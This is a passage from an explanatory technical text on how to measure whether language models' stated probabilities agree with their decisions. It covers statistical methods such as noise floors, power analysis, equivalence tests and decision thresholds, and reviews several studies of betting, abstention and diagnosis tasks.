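The prefixes affected decisions as well as reported probabilities. A second experiment used 20 prefixes per case, collected probability reports and decisions after each prefix, and used each kind of response to predict the other. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both responses came from the same prefix. Responses from a different prefix still had some predictive value, so the instances partly agreed. An agent's earlier text in a real task is much longer than these prefixes and includes tool output, so its intraclass correlation could be higher or lower, and an experimenter should estimate it from a pilot.

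### Turning the answers into a difference

Take the bare answer of 9% and the embedded answer of 30%. The signed difference is 30 − 9 = +21 percentage points, and the absolute difference is 21 points. The difference in log-odds is ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 1.47, a 4.3-fold rise in the odds of failure. (Saying that the probability is 3.3 times as high is also correct, but that ratio is no use near 100%, where probabilities have no room to grow.)

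A shift can be larger than another in points but smaller in log-odds. Going from 50% to 51% adds one point but only 0.04 in log-odds. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds slightly less than one point but 2.3 in log-odds, as much as the alarm for disk 17. Log-odds are better for measuring how much imaginary evidence the task has added. Points are easier to relate to costs, because the expected cost of leaving a disk in place rises in proportion to the probability of failure.

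Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and models sometimes state those figures. Smolin and Wilder move such answers to 0.01% and 99.99% when they fit their model. This is reasonable, but it gives a stated zero log-odds of −9.2, which is 4.6 below an answer of 1%, so a few zeros can dominate an average. Reporting the number of zeros separately and repeating the analysis with a limit of 0.1% shows how much the results depend on this choice.

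The result also depends on whether the experimenter averages the runs before or after converting probabilities to log-odds. If one run gives 1% and another gives 59%, the average probability is 30%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 11%. Neither method is wrong, but an experimenter who chooses between them after seeing the data can make the measured gap larger or smaller.

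With more than one matched pair, the obvious summary is the mean signed difference, and it can hide almost everything. Here are four disks with different evidence, each in both versions:

| Disk | Bare question | Embedded task | Difference in points | Action at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 9% | 30% | +21 | Changes from keep to replace |
| 18 | 30% | 9% | −21 | Changes from replace to keep |
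| 19 | 9% | 12% | +3 | Unchanged |
| 20 | 12% | 9% | −3 | Unchanged |

The mean signed difference is zero, although the task has reversed the decision for half of the disks. The mean absolute difference is 12 points. The *root mean square difference*, which is the square root of the average squared difference, is 15 points. It is larger because squaring gives more weight to the two big shifts. A report on consistency needs both the mean signed difference, which shows whether tasks generally push probabilities up or down, and the root mean square difference, which shows how far apart the two answers typically are.

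### The noise floor

A model asked the same bare question twice will often give different answers. The *noise floor* is the variation in answers when the same version is asked again or reworded without changing its meaning. Absolute and root mean square differences can't be negative, so noise alone makes them positive. A 12-point gap between the two versions therefore means little until we know how large the gap would be between two identical versions.

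Yamin and colleagues asked bare questions about patients, first with a standard prompt and then with a prompt announcing that they would score the answers by mean squared error. Forecasters do best under this rule, on average, by reporting the probability they actually hold, so the announcement gives no reason to change the answer. A rule based on absolute error would give a reason, because someone who puts the probability of failure at 9% minimises their expected absolute error by answering 0%. They used 200 cases and five repetitions for each of four medical tasks.

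The table gives averages over the four tasks, in percentage points. Noise alone should make two independent answers differ by √2 times the standard deviation of a single answer, because their variances add. The third column includes this factor.

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Difference to expect from noise | Root mean square difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
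| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 13.6 | 21.8 |

Only Llama 4 Scout changed its answers by more than noise would explain. For the other models, mentioning the scoring rule had no effect that this experiment could detect. The low values for GPT-5 are odd. If its answers were independent, the difference between prompts should be at least as large as the standard deviation in the second column, but with high reasoning it is 7.0 against 8.9. Either the paired answers were not independent or the standard deviation includes some other variation, so these noise floors are best treated as approximate.

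The floor also varies from task to task, so a single average for the model can hide differences between tasks. For Llama 4 Scout, the raw differences between prompts were almost the same for heart disease (24.0 points) and diabetes (25.2 points), but its repeated answers had a standard deviation of 15.9 points for heart disease and only 4.0 for diabetes. If both prompts produce equally noisy answers, one can remove the noise by subtracting twice the variance from the squared difference and taking the square root. This leaves about 8 points for heart disease, √(24.0² − 2 × 15.9²), and about 25 for diabetes.

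For the data centre, the experimenter can collect two batches of answers to the bare question and two from the embedded task. The differences between batches of the same version give the noise floor. The two embedded batches should come from separate runs of the task, because repeated answers from one branch point leave out the variation between prefixes. One harmless rewording of each version is also worth including. If "What is the probability that disk 17 is failing?" and "How likely is it that disk 17 is failing?" produce answers ten points apart, a ten-point gap between the bare question and the task is no evidence of inconsistency.

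### How many answers are enough

Suppose a pilot shows that answers about disk 17 have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds in both versions, and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.5. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. With n independent answers per version, the requirement is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / 0.5² ≈ 40.

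A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for the test to reach significance 80% of the time. With 40 answers per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.18, so a true difference of 0.5 meets this combined requirement of 2.8 standard errors. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.25 takes about 160 answers per version, while detecting the log-odds difference of 1.47 between 9% and 30% takes only about six.

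All of this assumes independent answers, and answers from the same prefix are not independent. Suppose the experimenter runs the task five times and draws five answers from a branch of each run, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The 25 answers are then worth

25 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 25 / 3 ≈ 8.3

independent ones. Drawing more answers from the same five runs hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only ten. To match 40 independent answers, the experimenter needs 40 runs with one answer each or 24 runs with five. Treating the 25 answers as independent would make the standard error of that version's average too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and would turn a lot of noise into apparently significant differences.

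Forty answers per version also answer the question only for disk 17. A claim about alarms in general needs many matched pairs, because the gap will vary from pair to pair. Suppose the gap averages 0.5 in log-odds, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 between pairs. With one answer per version, it takes about 72 pairs, or 144 answers, to detect the average gap. With five independent answers per version, it takes 40 pairs, but 400 answers. It is therefore better to spend the budget on more pairs than on more answers per pair, unless writing another sound pair costs more than running the model, which it may well do. Some repetition is still necessary to measure the noise floor, because one answer per version can't show which individual pairs have changed.

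### Testing for agreement

An experiment with too few answers can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that the two versions agree. Suppose an experimenter draws five answers per version, and they average 9% in the bare question and 15% in the task. The difference is 0.58 in log-odds. If the log-odds in each version have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 1.7. The difference is not significant because the interval contains zero, but the interval also contains 1.47, so the task may well have multiplied the odds of failure by 4.3.

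An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and looks for evidence against it. The experimenter chooses the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, in advance and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The common procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to rule out a difference below minus the margin. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

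The margin should depend on how the probability will be used. With a margin of 0.5 in log-odds, an answer of 9% in the bare question could correspond to anything from 5.7% to 14% in the task. That is acceptable if the company replaces disks when the probability is above 20%. If the threshold is 10%, the margin is far too wide, because a shift of 0.12 is enough to reverse the decision. If the true difference is zero and the standard deviation is again 0.8, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about 44 independent answers per version with a margin of 0.5, and more than 700 with a margin of 0.12.

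A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass. With 100 answers per version and an observed difference of 0.25, the 90% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.44, so the task has almost certainly raised the probability, but by less than the margin. For a company with a 20% threshold, this is a good result, and it is more informative than a significance test alone.

An equivalence test on the mean signed difference can miss large differences within pairs, because positive and negative differences cancel. The four disks in the table above have a mean difference of zero, and with enough such disks the test would pass at any margin. The experimenter should therefore also apply a margin to the individual pairs, for example by requiring that the root mean square difference be below it after removing the noise, or that nearly all pairs fall within it.

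## Comparing stated probabilities with actions when the payoffs are known

An agent often acts without stating a probability. The maintenance agent may order a replacement for disk 17, for example, and the experimenter must work out which probabilities would justify the order. The experimenter can do this if the costs are known, because they determine the *decision threshold*, the probability above which an action becomes the better choice.

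### From costs to a threshold

Let a needless replacement cost 1 unit and a missed failure cost r units, and let p be the probability that the disk is failing. Replacing the disk has an expected cost of 1 − p, since the money is wasted only if the disk is healthy. Leaving it in place has an expected cost of rp. Replacing is cheaper when

1 − p < rp, or equivalently p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 4, this gives the company's 20% threshold. At a probability of 9%, replacing costs 0.91 on average and leaving costs 0.36, so leaving is better. Replacing is better at 30%, where it costs 0.70 on average, compared with 1.20 for leaving.

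One action shows only which side of the threshold the agent is on. An agent that replaces the disk at r = 4 might put the probability at 21% or at 99%. Repeating the choice with different costs narrows the range:

| Cost of a missed failure (r) | Threshold | Best action at 9% | Best action at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Leave | Leave |
| 4 | 20% | Leave | Replace |
| 9 | 10% | Leave | Replace |
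| 19 | 5% | Replace | Replace |

An agent that replaces the disk only at r = 19 acts as if the probability were between 5% and 10%. One that also replaces it at 4 and 9 acts as if it were between 20% and 33.3%. This assumes that the agent minimises expected cost and cares about nothing except the costs in its instructions. (Yamin and colleagues' tests, which come later, do without known payoffs.)

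If the agent has also stated a probability, the experimenter can use it to calculate the expected loss from an action that contradicts it. This loss, called *regret*, equals (r + 1) times the distance between the stated probability and the threshold. An agent that states a probability of 9% and replaces the disk anyway has a regret of 5 × 0.11 = 0.55, more than half the loss from a needless replacement. At a stated probability of 19%, the regret is only 0.05.

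### Betting against one's own forecast

A contract that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if an event happens is worth buying only if the event's probability is above 45%. Pal and colleagues took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. In one prompt, they asked for the model's confidence. In another, they gave the model $100 and the market price and told it to bet so as to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money, which calls for smaller, safer bets.

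In a warm-up with a fair coin priced at 25% or 75%, six of the seven models bet on the favourable side all four times, which showed that they could do the task. On the real questions, agreement between bets and confidence never exceeded 79%, and some models, including the GPT models, bet against their confidence more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the bets implied by their confidence than not betting at all would have been.

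However, the two prompts contained different evidence. Only the betting prompt showed the market price, which summarises the opinions of many forecasters, and it included an instruction to form a fresh estimate before betting. A sensible model could well revise its estimate after seeing the price. But if it had said 70% and then moved part of the way towards a price of 45%, its estimate would still be above 45%, so it should still bet on yes. Taking the price into account therefore explains smaller bets much better than bets on the other side.

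Random variation can reverse a bet. If a model's first answer is five points above the price and its fresh estimate varies around that answer with a standard deviation of ten points, the estimate will fall below the price 31% of the time. Such noise can pull agreement down towards 50% but not below it, so the results for the GPT models need a systematic cause. The prompt may be one, because its worked example shows a trader betting on yes, whereas the coin-toss prompt has one example for each side. Running the bets again with an example for each side would show whether this matters.

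Some of the mismatch also comes from using the token probability of a true-or-false answer as a measure of confidence. A model that gives an event a 30% chance should bet on yes at a price of 20%. But its token probability for "true" will be close to zero, so the comparison would wrongly count the bet as a contradiction. Stated probabilities don't have this problem, but bets contradicted those too.

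### Searching and standing firm

Pal and colleagues' other two tasks set no numerical payoffs, so they show only whether a model is more cautious when it is less confident. In one, the model was given 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool guaranteed to give the right answer, but was told to use it only if unsure. In the other, the model answered questions about code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. A user then told it its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it kept its answer.

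For both tasks, the researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model answered without searching or, in the challenge task, kept its answer. A score of +1 means that this rate rises steadily with confidence, and 0 means no relation. In the search task, most scores were positive but moderate, though they were close to zero for Llama with token probabilities and for Mistral with stated confidence. The table shows the average scores in the challenge task. For the last column, which covers only the open models, the researchers sampled 100 answers and counted how many agreed with the original one.

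| Model | Coin bets on the right side | Challenge score, token probabilities | Challenge score, repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 4 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 of 4 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 4 of 4 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 4 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 0.84 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 of 4 | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 4 | 0.44 | – |

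Llama looks almost random by one measure of confidence and fairly consistent by the other. On the factual questions alone, its two scores were −0.89 and 0.64. With only ten groups, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about a third, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between Llama's two scores is far too large to be only chance. At least part of the gap between belief and action therefore depends on how the experimenter measures belief. Pal and colleagues find this explanation convincing, but they also find it plausible that the models' behaviour is fragile, and they leave open how much each contributes.

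They also asked the open models to add a confidence figure at the end of each answer. This raised the challenge score by an average of 0.19 when they measured confidence from repeated samples, but by only 0.01 when they measured it from token probabilities.

### Abstaining when mistakes are expensive

A model that may decline to answer faces the same kind of decision as the maintenance agent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile if the model's confidence c satisfies c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, which means c ≥ λ/(1 + λ). This is the disk rule with r = λ, because the model should abstain when its probability of error exceeds 1/(λ + 1). The model should answer only if it is at least 90.9% confident at λ = 10, or 99% confident at λ = 100.

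The study tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer, using very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty changed, which is correct, since a penalty is not evidence about the answer. But they also kept answering nearly everything. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

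The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. "Agreement" is the share of questions on which the model's choice matched the one implied by its stated confidence. The last two columns give the average score divided by 1 + λ, first for the model's own choices and then for choices the researchers made by applying the threshold to its stated confidence.

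| Model | Mean confidence | Agreement | Score, own choices | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |

Every model would have done much better if ordinary software had used its stated confidence to decide whether to answer. But a high agreement rate does not show good judgement here, because when a model almost never abstains, the rate is simply the share of questions on which its stated confidence is above the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest rate of the ten models because it so often stated near-certainty, usually wrongly, and following its confidence would still have led to heavy penalties. Agreement was also high when penalties were low, but a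 model that always answers will agree with a low threshold even if its confidence plays no part in the decision.

An action can also be better than the stated number. On school mathematics with high penalties, GPT-5-nano's choices agreed with its confidence only 2% of the time. Its confidence averaged 81%, which called for abstaining, but it was right on roughly 97% of the questions. It scored slightly better by answering than it would have by following its own number. (Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's "true" internal probability might fit its decisions better than the one it states.)

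*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and measured its confidence from rescaled token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with abstention allowed. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, the threshold implied by a penalty of λ ≈ 3.3. The model's stated confidence also helped predict abstention.

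Adding or subtracting an activation pattern associated with high confidence also moved Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. In a further test, the models were told which threshold to use, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Both the instructed threshold and the models' earlier confidence strongly predicted abstention.

Differences in prompt wording probably account for much of the disagreement between these two studies. Wang and colleagues told models to "Provide your best answer" and mentioned abstention in the scoring rule. Kumaran and colleagues warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". Whether Gemma seems to follow its threshold can depend on the prompt. With the threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then wrote 20 paraphrases,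 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%, and used the most effective one for the main experiment. Results from a prompt selected this way show that Gemma can abstain when told to, but not how often it would do so under an untuned instruction.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder looked for a single number that would explain many replies, instead of treating one reply as the model's belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. For kidney disease, a case is a patient profile, and the decision is whether to recommend screening. For the game Werewolf, a case is a transcript, and the decision is whether to vote to eliminate a particular player. For social science, a case describes an experiment with two conditions, and the decision is which condition to test further.

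Nine models gave 16 outputs per case, each in response to a separate prompt:

- one numerical probability;
- one choice from a verbal scale and one from five probability ranges;
- one decision with no stated costs or threshold;
- four decisions with a stated probability threshold;
- four decisions with stated costs for the two kinds of error;
- four decisions about whether to accept a bet.

The models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

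The *latent belief* z is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers infer for each case. They assume that once z is known, the 16 outputs are independent of each other, so any connection between a model's answers has to pass through this one number. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of choosing "yes" (a = 1) follows

log-odds of Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Because βⱼ is positive, a higher belief makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to choose either option when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at log-odds(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. The value of z at that point is the model's fitted decision threshold. Suppose a maintenance agent has a fitted threshold of 20% and β = 3, which makes α about 4.16. It would replace about 6% of disks at z = 9.2% and 83% at z = 30%. A larger β would make the switch more abrupt.

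The numerical probability follows a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. Its average is z, so z can be read as a probability, and the stated numbers lie closer to z when φ is larger. The verbal scale and the probability ranges have a similar formula with several cut-off points.

Smolin and Wilder fitted these parameters separately for each model and domain, on about 64% of the cases. They used another 16% to decide when to stop fitting and tested on the remaining 20%. For a new case, Bayes' rule gives the likely values of z:

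P(z | observed outputs) ∝ P(z) × the product of Pr(output | z) over the observed outputs.

P(z) is the distribution of beliefs across cases before any output is observed. The researchers inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, which they had held back. They also did the reverse, predicting held-back reports from the decisions.

The measure of success is *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Using two latent numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions, so using a single number doesn't discard much predictable behaviour.

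A sterner test asks for predictions about a kind of decision that the fitted model has never seen. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate αⱼ and βⱼ with shared values and put in the threshold τⱼ that each prompt implied:

log-odds of Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β × [log-odds(z) − log-odds(τⱼ)].

They fitted this formula to two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and used it to predict decisions in the third, then did the same with the three domains. For the best models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions. In the formula, choices shift as τ changes, so the predictions would be very unlikely to fit this well if those models ignored their payoffs.

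The earlier finding that one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models is also based on concordance. Smolin and Wilder counted only the concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if all the other outputs together gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

### Three ways of stating the same payoffs

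High concordance does not require a model to respect its instructions. A model that always replaced disks above 60% and never below, when told to use 20%, would be perfectly predictable and still wrong. Smolin and Wilder therefore also compared each fitted threshold with the one in the prompt. For r = 4, the prompts state the payoffs in three equivalent ways:

- take the action if the probability is at least 20%;
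- a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm;
- a bet gains 4 points if the event is real and loses 1 point if it is not.

GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed thresholds in all three framings, but weaker models' thresholds shifted with the framing. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in the other framings.

This need not be a mistake. The three prompts are equivalent only for an agent that cares about average points, and a risk-averse agent would need better odds before betting. For example, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its points and starts with 100 points should accept the bet above a probability of 20.4%, so its risk aversion barely affects its choices. If it starts with only 2 points, the threshold rises to 38.7%. An agent that counts losses twice as heavily as gains would need 33.3% whatever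 it starts with. The prompts don't give a starting balance, so Smolin and Wilder cannot rule out risk aversion, and they take no stance on whether the framing effects are rational.

The cost framing can test whether risk aversion explains the betting result. Doing nothing is the risky option in this framing, because a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, so risk aversion should make an agent act at a lower probability. For example, if the agent's dislike of a cost is proportional to the cost squared, a missed case weighs 16 times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold falls from 20% to 5.9%. A risk-averse model should therefore have a threshold above 20% for the bet and below 20% for the costs. If its threshold is above 20% in both framings, risk aversion alone can't be the reason. A more mundane possible explanation for the betting result is that the prompt asks whether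 the model would recommend accepting the bet, and training may have made the model less likely to recommend gambling to anyone.

Risk aversion does not explain the most striking results of the other studies. In Pal and colleagues' test, it could make a model bet less, but it would not make a model bet on the side it considers overpriced, because that bet adds risk and, by the model's own probabilities, loses money on average. In Wang and colleagues' test, answering is the risky choice, so a risk-averse model would abstain more often than the threshold requires, but the models abstained far less often.

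### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | Strongest models | Probability of what | Standard of agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues (betting) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A future event | Bet on the side the confidence favours | At most 79% agreement |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini | The model's own answer being right | Answer only above the threshold | 12% to 62% agreement on the hardest questions, at high penalties |
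| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B | The model's own answer being right | Abstain more at lower confidence | Confidence strongly predicts abstention |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | A hidden fact about a case | Right order of cases; fitted threshold near the instructed one | Good agreement in the best models |

Better models account for some of the difference. Smolin and Wilder found a clear improvement with capability when using a single method, and neither Pal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested anything as recent as GPT-5.6. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o acted on its confidence in some tests but not in others. It bet against its own confidence most of the time, yet its abstentions followed its confidence closely, and it was among the most consistent models when users challenged its answers.

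The studies used different tasks. The betting prompt added a market price, while Smolin and Wilder gave the same case description with every question. Smolin and Wilder's thresholds run from 5% to 33.3%, where even a rough estimate can settle many cases. Wang and colleagues' high penalties put the threshold above 90%, where models have to distinguish 95% from 99% to choose correctly, and stated probabilities are often too coarse for that. But coarseness doesn't explain why GPT-5-nano kept answering the hardest questions, where its average confidence was 51%, far below the threshold. A habit of answering questions, acquired in training, would explain it better, and Wang and colleagues suggest something similar.

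Some of the conflict between the findings comes from using two different standards of agreement. Suppose an agent with r = 4 states probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 60% for five disks and replaces only the last. The disk it replaces has the highest probability, so its concordance is 1. But it should have replaced three disks, so its choices agree with the threshold in only three cases out of five. This agent would pass Kumaran and colleagues' free-abstention test, which checks whether confidence predicts the choice and lets the model choose its own threshold. Wang and colleagues would count the two disks it wrongly kept as errors.

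A model's stated probability may also reflect its readiness to act, as well as its estimate of the truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer questions, rate their confidence and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or withdraw it. Across eight combinations of model and question set, confidence on a verbal scale separated kept answers from withdrawn ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. The median advantage was 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. Stated confidence could therefore agree well with a model's actions partly because it measures this readiness. The study tested models' confidence in their own answers, and a probability that a disk is failing may behave differently.

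None of these studies gave the same recent models every task and scored the results by every measure. That experiment would be fairly cheap to run, and it could use Smolin and Wilder's cases with thresholds from 5% to 99% and report both the concordance and the fitted threshold. Until somebody does it, the most plausible reading is that strong models can turn a probability into a suitable decision when a single prompt clearly states the case and the payoffs, but do so unreliably when the prompt or their training favours one action.

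### From single decisions to long tasks

An agent's prompt often does have this kind of influence, and Smolin and Wilder leave tasks with more than one decision to future work. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) comes closer to an agent's situation by asking for probabilities during a game called Regent Chess. In another study of games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the gap between belief and action remained when the model had stated its belief, so reading beliefs from activations can't be the only cause of the gap.

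The closest thing here to a long task is a small maze. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They estimated from the model's activations where it believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best available one. Reasoning first reduced the gap but did not close it, with an average loss of 0.268 compared with 0.467 when the model was forced to move at once.

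The inferred values predicted only 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, so some of the remaining loss may come from errors in those values. At each step, the model was also shown the whole maze but none of its earlier moves. Each run was therefore a series of single decisions, without the accumulated text that distinguishes a real agentic task from a bare question.

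For the data centre, the experimenter can combine the cost table with branches. After the alarm for disk 17 arrives, the experimenter asks for the probability in the first branch. In the others, the experimenter removes the old 20% rule, sets the cost of a missed failure to 2, 4, 9 or 19 times that of a needless replacement, and lets the agent choose, repeating each version enough times to average out random variation. If the bare answer was 9%, the first branch answers 30%, and the others replace the disk at ratios of 4, 9 and 19 but not 2, then the task has changed the agent's probability and the agent is acting on the new one. If the first branch instead answers 9% and the others still replace the disk at a ratio of 4, the task has left the probability unchanged but the agent has failed to act on it.

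## Testing actions against stated probabilities when the payoffs are unknown

The company in the disk example tells its agent that a missed failure is four times as bad as a needless replacement. Real instructions rarely include such a figure. An agent told only to keep the data centre running may treat a missed failure as twenty times as bad, which would make it sensible to replace a disk at a stated probability of 9%. When the payoffs are unknown, only a large set of actions can contradict the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues worked out two patterns that a roughly rational agent's actions must show, whatever its payoffs.

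### A nearly rational agent

Their agent uses its probability that the disk is failing to work out the average payoff of each action, then decides how often to take each one. It usually picks the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, because the model includes a penalty for being decisive. The penalty stands for whatever keeps the agent's choices from being perfect, and without it the agent would always take the best action.

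Let u(a, 1) be the payoff of action a if the disk is failing and u(a, 0) its payoff if the disk is healthy. At probability p, the average payoff is

v_a(p) = (1 − p) × u(a, 0) + p × u(a, 1).

The agent chooses the frequencies q_a that maximise

Σ q_a × v_a(p) − C(q).

The cost C can be any strictly convex function, meaning that its value for a mixture of two different sets of frequencies is always lower than the average of its values for the two sets. One common choice of C makes the log-odds of replacing a disk proportional to the difference in average payoff. With the company's costs, that difference is 5p − 1. If the log-odds are five times this difference, the agent replaces about 6% of disks when p is 9% and about 92% when p is 30%.

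The experimenter needs to know neither u nor C, because both conditions hold for all payoffs and all costs of this kind.

### Sufficiency

*Sufficiency* means that once the stated probability is known, the action doesn't help predict the outcome. Suppose two agents each state a 30% probability of failing for each of 200 disks, and 60 of those disks turn out to be failing. Each agent replaces 100 of the disks.

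| Agent | Failing among the 100 replaced | Failing among the 100 kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | Passes |
| B | 50 | 10 | Fails |

Agent B's choices separate bad disks from good ones, so they depend on information that its stated probability leaves out. A nearly rational agent that reported its real probability couldn't do this, because the evidence would affect its choices only through that probability. Among disks with the same probability, chance alone would decide which ones it replaced.

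The stated probabilities don't have to be calibrated. Agent A would also pass if only 18 of the 200 disks were failing, as long as those 18 were split evenly between the two groups. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition still holds for an agent that is averse to losses or distorts probabilities, provided it does so in the same way for every case, so consistent loss aversion can't explain a failure.

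When payoffs vary between cases, an agent's actions can appear inconsistent with its stated probabilities even if they are consistent. For example, an agent might be especially protective of disks that hold customer records. If those disks also fail more often than others with the same stated probability, the agent's choices will predict failure even though it never used the presence of customer records as evidence about failure.

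### Monotonicity

The other condition concerns how choices change as the stated probability rises. Two more agents can either keep or replace a disk:

| Stated probability | Replaced by agent C | Replaced by agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% to 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Above 30% | 90% | 30% |

Agent C passes, but Agent D fails because no fixed payoffs could make replacement more attractive as the probability rises to 30% and then less attractive beyond that.

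For more than two actions, let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), the amount by which action a is better when the disk is failing than when it is healthy. With the company's costs, d is +1 for replacing and −4 for keeping. *Monotonicity* requires that the average of d over the agent's choices,

m(p) = Σ q_a(p) × d_a,

never falls as p rises. The proof is short. Suppose the agent chooses frequencies q at probability p and q′ at a higher probability p′. Each must be at least as good as the other at its own probability:

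q · v(p) − C(q) ≥ q′ · v(p) − C(q′)

q′ · v(p′) − C(q′) ≥ q · v(p′) − C(q)

Adding the two lines cancels the unknown costs and leaves (p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0, so m(p′) can't be smaller than m(p).

This version allows for intermediate actions. An agent that can also order an inspection can still pass if it inspects few disks at low probabilities, many at middling ones and few at high ones.

Since the experimenter doesn't know d, a program searches for the values between 0 and 1 that make the smallest rise in m between neighbouring groups as large as possible. That smallest rise is the *margin*. It is 0.35 for agent C and −0.30 for agent D, and a negative margin means that no payoffs can explain the choices. The search can also reverse the actions, so an agent that replaced 90% of the safest disks and 5% of the most dangerous would also get 0.35, because it might want the data centre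 to fail. An experimenter who is willing to rule out that motive should fix the direction beforehand.

### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran these tests on the same models and medical tasks as their comparison of prompts, again with 200 cases and five repetitions per task. The models had to judge whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. The heart cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US telephone survey. An expert in paediatrics built the probability models for the fever and colic tasks.

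One prompt described a patient and asked for a probability. Another, in a separate context, gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The replies amount to three actions: yes, no and defer. Neither prompt mentions payoffs, and neither is part of a longer task, so the experiment compares a bare report with a one-step decision. The decision prompt explains "Yes" as meaning that the patient is "likely" to have the condition. That makes the action almost a second report of the probability, so it probably agrees with the stated probability more readily than an order to replace a disk would.

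To measure failures of sufficiency, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the model's action from its stated probability, then trained it again with the true outcome as an additional input. If sufficiency holds, adding the outcome should not improve the predictions. The table shows how much adding it reduced the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the action the model took.

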